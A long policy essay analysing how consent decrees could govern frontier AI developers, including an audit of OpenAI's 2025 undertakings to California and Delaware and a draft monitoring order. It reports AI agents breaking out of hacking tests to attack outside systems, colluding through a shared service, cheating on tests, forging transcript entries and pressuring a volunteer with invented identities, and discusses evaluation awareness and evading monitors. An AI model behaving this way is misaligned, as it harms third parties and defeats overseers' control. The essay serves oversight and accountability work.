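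O'Connor would have achieved little by denying the prosecutors' motion to dismiss, because the agreement was already in force and bound them not to pursue Boeing either way. The families' lawyer, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says the department had never bound itself this way in more than 70 years of such dismissals. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) found no rule against it and noted that prosecutors in an earlier case had also promised not to prosecute before the case was dismissed. The court also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was wise. It denied a rehearing in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

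The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that it is still unsettled whether judges can ever set such agreements aside. But O'Connor rejected a deal with an independent monitor, partly because it gave the court no role in choosing or supervising that monitor, and unfortunately the government came back with a deal that used a consultant instead and took a form he could not reject.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

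An expert who certifies a drug plant checks it against detailed federal rules on equipment, cleaning, testing and records. A drug made in violation of those rules is legally "adulterated" even if the drug itself is fine, so the FDA doesn't need to prove that it harmed anyone. The United States has no comparable engineering requirements for frontier AI. The federal government's AI risk management framework is voluntary, and the state laws mostly make developers follow frameworks they write themselves. An expert asked to certify that OpenAI's testing is "safe" would have no set standard to apply, like the experts in Judge Tjoflat's imaginary LabMD hearing. The settlement would have to set those rules itself, at least for the activity it stops.

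Few people are trained to inspect frontier AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and nonprofits such as METR have tested them, but largely because developers agreed to give them access. The FDA has statutory authority to enter drug plants, and its decree with Genzyme added further inspection rights. A state attorney general has lawyers and subpoenas but no AI inspectors, so a settlement would need to provide them, perhaps by placing engineers inside the company as the antitrust judgments did, and make the developer pay for their time.

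The power to stop work is the largest gap. The FDA could block Ranbaxy's imports years before the company agreed to anything. The FAA grounded 171 planes the day after the Portland accident and then capped 737 Max production at 38 a month, a limit it kept until October 2025. Neither step depended on Boeing's agreement with prosecutors. California has to persuade a judge before it can halt OpenAI's tests. The European Commission has more authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, demand that a developer restrict or withdraw one, and fine a developer that refuses. But that power is aimed at models on the European market and might not reach an unreleased model in an American test environment.

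A company under FDA investigation has a strong reason to accept a strict settlement because it knows the agency can hurt it without one. An AI developer has less to fear, so it will ask for more in return for a clause that lets an official stop its work by letter. But standards, inspectors and the power to stop work are not enough by themselves. Aviation had all three, and the FAA had been warning Boeing about its removal records since 2019.

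Some AI work would be easier to stop than drug production. The FDA had to exempt Cerezyme because patients who needed it had no alternative, but few customers would notice if a state stopped one developer's hacking tests for a month. Stopping a model that hospitals or power companies relied on would be much harder, so a government should secure the right to order a halt before they come to depend on it.

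A frontier order should also apply to research, which the drug decree exempted. Genzyme could keep making drugs at Allston for research and equipment tests because those drugs would not reach ordinary patients, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during research.

The drug procedure is also too slow to copy in full. Genzyme had up to 185 days only to propose its repairs. At its late-2025 pace, OpenAI would release about three models in that time. Drug makers can take months to certify a process because they will repeat it for years, with each batch meant to be identical. Every new AI model is different from the last, so certifying one gives little assurance about the next. A test environment changes less, so it is a better place to try a stop-and-certify clause.

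## Auditing OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to California and Delaware

OpenAI has a committee that can halt the release of a model. In October 2025, OpenAI needed California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring, so it promised them that the committee would keep this power and that directors would ignore profit when deciding questions of safety. These undertakings are the closest thing yet to a safety settlement with a frontier developer, and they have been in force for just over a year.

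### How two states gained leverage

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later created a business to raise money, but kept control of it and capped investors' returns. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

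According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to analyze the recapitalization. California's authority over charities also covers those incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California.

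OpenAI was also in a hurry because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have cost it that money by delaying the restructuring.

The states won their biggest concession before anyone drafted the final terms. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. California's memorandum of understanding is dated October 27, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. OpenAI then completed the restructuring, and the states lost most of their leverage.

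### What California obtained

The California Attorney General (2025) published the whole MOU. Many of its 28 paragraphs deal with shares, board seats and the location of OpenAI's headquarters.

Under paragraph 8, the strictest safety rule, the charter of the business must require its directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but OpenAI's directors may not consider those interests when they decide, for example, whether a model is safe enough to release.

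A breach of this rule would be very hard to prove. The mission does not mention safety, and OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety (Fortune, 2026). Suppose California accused the directors of approving an early launch for the money. A director could testify that the launch helped humanity by giving doctors a better tool, or by keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, so the state would need internal messages to show that they were a pretext.

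Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit, where it oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. The nonprofit and the business must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The MOU does not list those actions. It describes the right as "consistent with current practice," so a judge would need evidence of what the committee did before the restructuring. The contract may be more precise. OpenAI had to send it to California but had not published it by September 2026.

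Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures," up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is valuable because OpenAI can rewrite the thresholds. In May 2026 it published a second safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, considers this framework weaker than the first. It omits a promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and it mostly covers models that people outside the company use. Paragraph 11 would let the committee halt the release of a model even if it satisfied both frameworks.

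It is less clear whether the committee can stop a test. Halting a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation. "Mitigation measures" could include ending an evaluation, but OpenAI could argue that the paragraph covers only releases. The nonprofit can also reduce the committee's authority. It only has to give California advance notice, and the MOU sets no minimum notice period.

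Three paragraphs set a deadline or a regular schedule:

- Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI one year to have a second director, besides the committee's chair, who sits only on the nonprofit's board.
- Paragraph 17 requires the business to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Paragraph 18 makes senior executives available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations."

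Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the business, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days sensibly begin only when the notice is complete. But the state gets no veto, so it would have to use that time to prepare a lawsuit. The paragraph also doesn't require notice of a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

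Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require this notice. Bonta could therefore bill the nonprofit for advice on a headquarters move to Texas, but not for an engineer's investigation of how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

Under paragraph 24, the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. The MOU has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, so in principle it could outlast a 20-year FTC order.

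### What the MOU leaves out

The MOU is not a court judgment, so California could not seek contempt if OpenAI dissolved the Safety and Security Committee. The state would first have to sue for breach of contract and win an order to restore the committee.

The MOU also sets no penalties. California could ask for damages, but it would struggle to prove a loss from a late report or a director's improper motive. A judge could order OpenAI to publish the report, but the MOU already requires that. The contract itself therefore gives OpenAI little financial reason to comply.

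No one has a continuing right to inspect OpenAI. The quarterly meetings depend on what executives choose to share. The technical committee that monitored Microsoft could read source code and interview engineers, while Bonta's office has to ask for information or use its general power to issue subpoenas.

Another gap in the MOU is that it defines only the nonprofit and the attorney general as parties, although the business has to carry out many of the duties. California would probably argue that the nonprofit must use its control to make the business comply. It would not need that argument if the business had also signed as a party.

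California avoided the worst mistake in the FTC's 2019 Facebook settlement by releasing no claims in the MOU. Paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other lawsuits. California's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so if OpenAI hid something important, the state could argue that the promise no longer holds. Undoing the restructuring would still be extremely hard, because OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026.

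### Delaware's version

Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments as California. Not For Private Gain counts 20 in the California agreement and finds matching paragraphs for 18 of them in Delaware's statement. The other two concern keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

California's paragraph 4 requires the business to *publish* the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement describes this commitment more strongly, saying that the business will *use* those principles to carry out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI can meet the requirement to publish that promise without making any plans to keep it.

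California has a signed agreement and a named court, while Delaware's main advantage is that its law governs the duties of directors on both boards. If the directors ignored the mission, Jennings could sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries without treating the statement as a contract. Having two states involved also gives the commitments some protection if either attorney general is replaced.

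### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published the most detailed audit so far. Its authors are Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They call the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but have given the states some credit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) judged the final deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the company's first plan.

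The audit found that OpenAI had met 5 of the 20 commitments. It presumed that another 8 had been met, generally because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated 1 as partly met, 3 as potentially breached and 1 as uncertain, and 2 were not yet due. The auditors were critics with good reason to look for a clear breach, and they did not find one. But they could confirm compliance with only five commitments, and OpenAI could meet four of those while running very dangerous tests, because they concern its headquarters, the nonprofit's voting shares, the wording of the mission and the publication of the Charter.

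The evidence for the fifth undertaking, the committee's power to halt releases, came from a lawsuit that neither state had brought. In May 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested delays of models twice, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is fairly good evidence, since Kolter was under oath and delays cost the company money. But the public does not know which dangers prompted the requests or how long the delays lasted. The committee is also older than the MOU, so it may have made one or both requests before that agreement.

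The partly met commitment is in paragraph 12, which says OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but Florida and some child safety experts say its protections are inadequate. The paragraph doesn't specify what the measures must achieve, so almost any new safety feature would satisfy it, even if the protections are inadequate.

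One of the three potential breaches concerns the mission-only rule, and the audit bases it mainly on the Hugging Face attack. Another concerns resources. Paragraph 13 entitles the nonprofit to whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs from the business, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision in a dispute. The audit found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff works on overseeing the business. Lack of money does not explain this. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that the nonprofit hired more people in 2026, but the hires that Not For Private Gain could identify worked on grants and general operations.

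The third potential breach concerns independence. The MOU requires most directors of the business to be independent. Altman is the board's only executive member, but the audit found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who had joined in July and run companies that buy its products. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the MOU. Altman, OpenAI's president and another director all held shares in Cerebras. These facts raise serious questions about conflicts of interest, but they may not amount to a breach, because the MOU lets the board decide which of its members are independent.

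OpenAI has since met one of the two commitments that were not yet due. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked there, to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards, and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the attack. Whatever the motive, OpenAI complied with the clause, which specified a number and a date.

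Whether OpenAI has met the annual report requirement is harder to judge, because the MOU sets no due date. OpenAI had not published a report by early September, and none appears to have followed by early December. Not For Private Gain expected one around the October anniversary, but OpenAI could answer that "at least annually" lets it publish at any time in 2026. The tax filing that Slashdot describes does not count, because it came from the nonprofit and paragraph 17 requires a report from the business.

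Even a report delivered on time could be useless, because the MOU requires only that it demonstrate progress toward the mission. OpenAI could fill it with medical discoveries and charitable grants. The audit calls for the report to explain how OpenAI interprets "safety and security," when the committee has used its powers and how the committee learned of incidents.

### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

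The attack was the committee's first major public test, and OpenAI had several chances to involve it beforehand. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed hacking evaluations on July 7, two days before Hugging Face logged the first hostile actions.

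The public does not know whether Kolter's committee heard about any of these events. If it did not, its approval right was useless because nobody brought it the decision, and an order could fix that by requiring staff to report such events. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, a reporting duty would not help, and the committee would need members or advisers with better judgment about dangerous tests.

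Not For Private Gain argues that the states had secured commitments about "precisely these types of decisions." That overstates paragraph 8, which binds directors and committee members, not the employees who appear to have made the decisions in June and July. Paragraph 9 fits better, because restarting a dangerous evaluation could be an action "relating to safety and security" that needs the committee's approval. The unpublished contract might settle whether that approval is needed.

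After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. This gave the committee a clear role, but the committee may also have to examine its own failures. Its members are part-time directors, who would need a lot of help to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did.

Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggests that OpenAI may not see the nonprofit mainly as an overseer. At the Musk trial, Taylor said that the business "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." The lawyer had asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so Taylor may have been distinguishing research from grants, not denying the committee's role. Still, it was odd that he didn't mention the committee, since it belongs to a board he chairs.

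OpenAI emphasizes what it has done since July. Boone reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behavior. In August the company said it had paused many training and evaluation runs until they met a stricter security standard. It has also asked California's governor for a stronger AI safety law, with independent audits and shutdown controls. These steps may well reduce the danger, but they do not show whether the committee ordered any of them or only learned about them from management.

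### Why California sued under other laws

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September to get details of the attack, then served a subpoena to compel answers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It did not rely on the meetings in paragraph 18. The state says OpenAI stonewalled, while Pusateri says the company has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and shared information.

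If the state is right, OpenAI may also have broken its promise to provide timely information. Executives were due to meet the attorney general's staff two or three times between the restructuring and late July, and OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorized message board since May 12. But the phrase "information about its operations" is vague enough that OpenAI could deny any duty to report particular incidents.

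The complaint does not appear to rely on the MOU. Its cover page and opening pages, published by the California Attorney General, do not mention the agreement. Breaking a contract generally does not by itself make a business practice "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta's choice makes sense. To prove a breach of paragraph 8, the state would have to show what directors were thinking. A deception claim avoids that problem and carries civil penalties, which the MOU lacks. The state could still raise the MOU in a later filing or a separate suit, because paragraph 23 preserves its rights.

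Bonta sued the nonprofit as well as the business. Under the MOU, the nonprofit is supposed to protect the public from unsafe decisions by the business, and the state now accuses both of endangering the public. The case is already in the San Francisco court that the MOU names for disputes, so a settlement could restate the MOU's safety paragraphs in a consent judgment there. The business would sign it too, and a breach could then lead directly to contempt.

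### Which promises outsiders can check

Most of what an outsider can verify about the agreement concerns OpenAI's corporate structure. The safety decisions are almost entirely hidden.

| Paragraph | Promise | Can an outsider check it? | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety | No, not without board papers or testimony | Disputed |
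| 9 | The committee approves actions on safety and security | No, unless OpenAI publishes the contract and the decisions | Unknown |
| 11 | The committee can halt releases | Only if OpenAI or a witness reveals what it did | Two formal requests for delay, at unknown dates |
| 14 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Yes, from the list of directors | OpenAI complied on September 9 |
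| 17 | The business publishes an annual report | Yes, though not whether the report is complete | No report apparent |
| 18 | OpenAI meets the state and provides timely information | No, but the state can | The state alleges stonewalling in its later investigation |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | Partly, because charter amendments are public but notices may not be | No known change that required notice |

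The state knows more than the public. It should have the contract between the nonprofit and the business, and it knows who attended the meetings. It may have good reasons to keep some of this confidential, especially details that would help an attacker. But publishing a list of the committee's decisions, with the date, the model and the business's response to each, would reveal few secrets and let people judge whether the committee does anything.

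Some critics doubt that any corporate structure can restrain a developer. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google's parent company, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that also has a trust to protect its mission. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. The two delays Kolter described are slight evidence against the strongest form of this claim, but they don't resolve the broader doubt, because a committee might delay a launch by a few weeks and still never challenge a decision worth billions.

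OpenAI has begun to admit outside inspectors. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot program in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The program has rules for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This is much closer to a standing monitor than anything in the MOU. But it is voluntary, and the MOU gives neither state a right to the assessors' findings or a way to stop OpenAI from ending the program. The pilot should still make it harder for OpenAI to tell Bonta's negotiators that inspectors inside the company would be impractical.

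## A draft order for a frontier developer, tested clause by clause

The illustrative draft order below applies to a hypothetical developer, the Company, whose agents broke out of a hacking test and into another business's systems. It keeps the Covered Test rules on listed connections, 30-minute stops and logs, and adds the duties that would make them work. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

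The Hugging Face attack and a smaller incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both show where such clauses could fail. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

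### The eight clauses

> 1. *Covered models.* "Covered Model" means every model the Company has trained or is training, released or not, unless it has scored below the limits in Appendix B on the hacking tests listed there. Each version counts as a separate model. The Company shall keep a register of Covered Models and give the Monitor the computing records needed to check the register.

A judge would struggle to apply the developer's own danger threshold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Experts could argue at length about "many" and "hardened," and OpenAI itself said only that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. The clause therefore covers every model until that model scores below a fixed limit.

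A company could get a low score by testing half-heartedly. AISI has shown that agents' measured ability changes when testers let them use more computing power, so Appendix B has to set that amount. A company could also leave a model off the register. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a favorable finding about a flagship product can mislead people if a riskier internal version goes unnoticed. Computing records can reveal a missing model, though Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically hard.

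> 2. *Containment.* Before each Covered Test, a person who did not build the test environment shall try every connection in Appendix A, including connections between agents that the Company intends to keep apart. That person shall also confirm that the task can be solved within the rules. Any later change to the environment voids these checks.

The words about agents and solvable tasks come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, but they found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Many had received an impossible task by mistake and looked for a way to cheat. Some of AISI's agents also wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules. Others misbehaved even when they had what they needed, so checking that a task is solvable reduces the risk but doesn't remove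 it.

AISI's exercise would have passed a connection check, because AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the internet. A company that listed "the internet" as a permitted connection would technically comply without containing its agents. Appendix A should require a specific address and a reason for each entry.

> 3. *Monitoring.* The Company shall monitor every agent that runs on a Covered Model inside the Company, while the agent runs, through a system that the agent cannot alter. Each month the Monitor shall stage 100 forbidden actions without warning. The Company shall stop at least 95 of them within 10 minutes.

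AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had begun misbehaving three days earlier. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no real-time monitoring built for the exercise. The 10-minute limit, like the 30-minute limit on escapes, therefore starts with the action rather than the alert.

A developer could most easily comply on paper by monitoring ordinary office agents closely and researchers' experiments loosely, so the Monitor should use the computing records to decide where to stage the test actions. Such tests are practical, since AISI already tries to defeat frontier developers' internal monitoring systems.

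> 4. *Incident reports.* Within 72 hours of the first alert, log entry or employee report that shows a loss-of-control incident, the Company shall send the State and the Monitor the date, the model, the systems reached and the original logs. It shall send a full account within 60 days. An incident includes any unlisted connection and any unauthorized change that an agent makes to monitoring or records. An honest error in the first report is not a breach if the Company corrects it.

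If the suspicious activity that OpenAI's staff noticed on June 27 broke the test's limits, this clause would have required a report by June 30, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The order sets two deadlines because early accounts are often incomplete. METR began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, received a broader set of almost 1,200 on its third visit, and substantially revised its findings. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months. A company could still hide a serious incident among hundreds of trivial reports, so each report should be ranked by a rule in the appendix, such as whether an agent reached someone else's system.

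> 5. *The Monitor.* The State shall appoint a Monitor with no financial ties to the Company. The Monitor may run any Covered Model, including one the Company has withdrawn. The Monitor may also inspect test environments and logs, and interview employees without managers present. The Company shall answer each request within two business days and supply the computing power the Monitor needs.

The clause lists specific powers because a general promise of access means little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers to give outside evaluators "sufficient access," but *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) finds no common understanding of what that requires. A company could also obstruct the Monitor by handing over everything at once. Many of the transcripts METR received ran to millions of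 *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, so the Monitor needs search tools and access to employees who can explain the records.

> 6. *Halt.* If a model makes an unlisted connection or alters its monitoring, the Company shall stop every Covered Test in that environment and in any copy of it. The Company shall not resume until the Monitor has repeated the failed check and certified in writing that the fault is gone. The Monitor shall decide within 14 days of receiving the Company's repair.

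As in the drug decrees, work stays stopped until an outsider has checked the repair. The Monitor certifies a narrow fact, for example that a connection that once worked no longer does, and doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. Without the words "any copy of it," the Company could restart the same test under another name. The Company could also close the one gap its agents found and leave similar ones open, so the Monitor should try related connections. The 14-day limit protects the Company from delays by the Monitor.

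> 7. *Revision.* The Monitor shall review the appendices every six months and before the Company tests a model that scores higher on Appendix B than any earlier model. The Monitor may change the appendices only to maintain the existing level of protection. Either side may ask the Court to review a change.

A limit based on a model's capabilities can become outdated within six months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, never broke into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, broke in on all 12 runs with its safeguards off, according to Constantin (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A limit based on what Sol could do would already need rewriting.

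The parties could formally comply by meeting twice a year and changing nothing, so the Monitor should have to explain in writing why each test in the appendix is still hard enough to distinguish dangerous models from the rest.

> 8. *Penalties and publication.* The Company shall pay the amount in Appendix C for each day of a breach. Every three months the Monitor shall publish the number of Covered Tests, staged actions, detections, incidents, halts and late reports, with a short account of each incident.

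According to the complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd losses of control it reported to California. The gap may partly reflect different ways of counting, so the Monitor should do the counting and use the same definitions in every summary. Otherwise, a company could cut its published total by treating 50 escapes as one event. Readers would also need the number of tests and the detection rate, because better monitoring finds more incidents, just as more testers found more errors in Microsoft's documents.

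At a hearing, the state would rely on the following evidence.

| Clause | What to measure | Who sees the evidence | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Test scores, and the register against computing records | The Monitor | A Covered Model missing from the register |
| Containment | Which connections work before a test | The Monitor, and the State on request | A test that starts without a valid check |
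| Monitoring | Staged actions stopped within 10 minutes | The Monitor; the public sees totals | Fewer than 95 out of 100 |
| Incident reports | Hours from the first sign to the report | The State and the Monitor | A late report or missing logs |
| The Monitor | Time taken to answer each request | The Monitor, and the judge in a dispute | A refusal, or an answer after two business days |
| Halt | Tests run between the event and the certificate | The Monitor, from the logs | Any Covered Test in that period |
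| Revision | Dates of reviews and of first tests | The State, the Company and the Monitor | Testing a higher-scoring model before the review |
| Penalties and publication | Days in breach, and the counts behind the summary | The State; the public sees the summary | Late payment, or withholding data for the summary |

### What outsiders can verify

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a few outsiders can learn from a company that cooperates. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They reconstructed how the agents organized the attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored,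 not to steal the answers.

California could not learn from the investigation whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, none of which covered how well the company's safeguards worked or its planned repairs would work. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

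About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created, all apparently small experiments. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. A judge could not use such records to decide whether a company had stopped a test within 30 minutes, so the log that the order requires should also give the time of every action.

METR also had far more material than three people could read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. A Monitor would face the same difficulty every week. Using models from a different developer would help, as would having people read a random sample of the transcripts in full.

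Outsiders are better at establishing what a model *can* do. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. When a model breaks into AISI's test network, that proves it can do so under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better-equipped attempt might succeed. Evaluators need to check the transcript carefully even after a success, since AISI has found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. AISI's access is also voluntary, Shepparton News notes, so a developer could withdraw it.

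Brundage and colleagues sort outside audits into four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. One at the second level takes months and can expose sloppy practices or selectively reported test results, but can still miss a secret training run. Only the top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged one of them very difficult and the other infeasible. The draft order would probably reach the second level, with some features of the third, such as continuing access. It is better suited to a developer that cuts corners than to one determined to deceive its Monitor.

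### Why the order does not require an aligned model

The shortest safety clause would be "the Company's models must be aligned," meaning that they must pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because nobody has a test that shows a model is aligned and experts disagree about what the word covers. The clause would therefore fail Tjoflat's imaginary hearing. The Company could also answer a contempt motion by saying that nobody knows how to comply.

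Behavioral tests are useful, but models increasingly recognize them. In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanies a new model, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported more signs of this awareness. Good behavior in a test may therefore be weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

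Bad behavior can be ambiguous too. AISI could not establish when its agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. If a court had to rule on an agent's intentions, each side could find support in the same transcript.

Clauses that require logs, limit access or set reporting deadlines avoid this problem because a judge can apply them without determining the model's goals. For example, whether an agent connected to an unlisted computer doesn't depend on how the agent interpreted the test. However, a company could obey every clause and still build a model with dangerous goals.

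The order can reduce that gap by tying other duties to the results of alignment tests. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The order could require the Company to run a named test of this kind, publish the result and use stricter containment if the rate of such attacks exceeds a set threshold. Nobody would have to prove what the model's goals were for the containment requirement to apply.

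### Finding an independent monitor

The state may have more trouble finding a Monitor than paying for one. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at the second level $1 million or more, and continuous work at the top levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be low, since METR used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days at OpenAI. But even $5 million is less than OpenAI's average revenue over four hours in 2025.

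There is no established profession to hire from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending an accreditation program for auditors. Hurel and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the security company Irregular as examples of a field they call nascent. Government institutes also have engineers, but a state attorney general does not control them, and their budgets vary widely. Britain has backed AISI with £360 million, while the American equivalent will get about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

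Many of the best candidates already work with the companies they would monitor. METR and Apollo, for example, are both in OpenAI's pilot program for outside assessors. METR took no payment for its August investigation, but it accepted the computing credits, and it depends on developers for continued access. It says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a court-ordered right of access would have less reason to worry about losing companies' cooperation.

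People who give advice about the auditing market may also have a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work at AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work or influence if the paper's recommendations succeed. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but a state should get a second opinion on how much auditing it needs.

A strict ban on past work with the Company could leave the state with almost nobody to appoint as Monitor. The state could instead appoint a lead Monitor from outside the AI industry, such as an experienced network security engineer, and let that person hire AI specialists for particular tasks. The lead would not be allowed any ties to the Company. The specialists would have to disclose any ties, and they could not check their own earlier work or take other work from the Company during the assignment. Most of the draft's duties concern connections,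 logs and deadlines, which a good security engineer can check without being an expert on how models work.

### Protecting weights and trade secrets

A Monitor with broad access is also a security risk. Hurel and colleagues list seven dangers of giving outsiders access, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Google supported their project and has an interest in limiting access, but stolen weights would still be dangerous.

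The order can avoid most of this risk because few of its checks require the weights. The Monitor can test connections, read logs and run a model on the Company's own computers without copying it. For the rare question that requires looking inside a model, the Monitor could work in a secure room on a device that the Company supplies and records. Researchers are also developing ways to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried one, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

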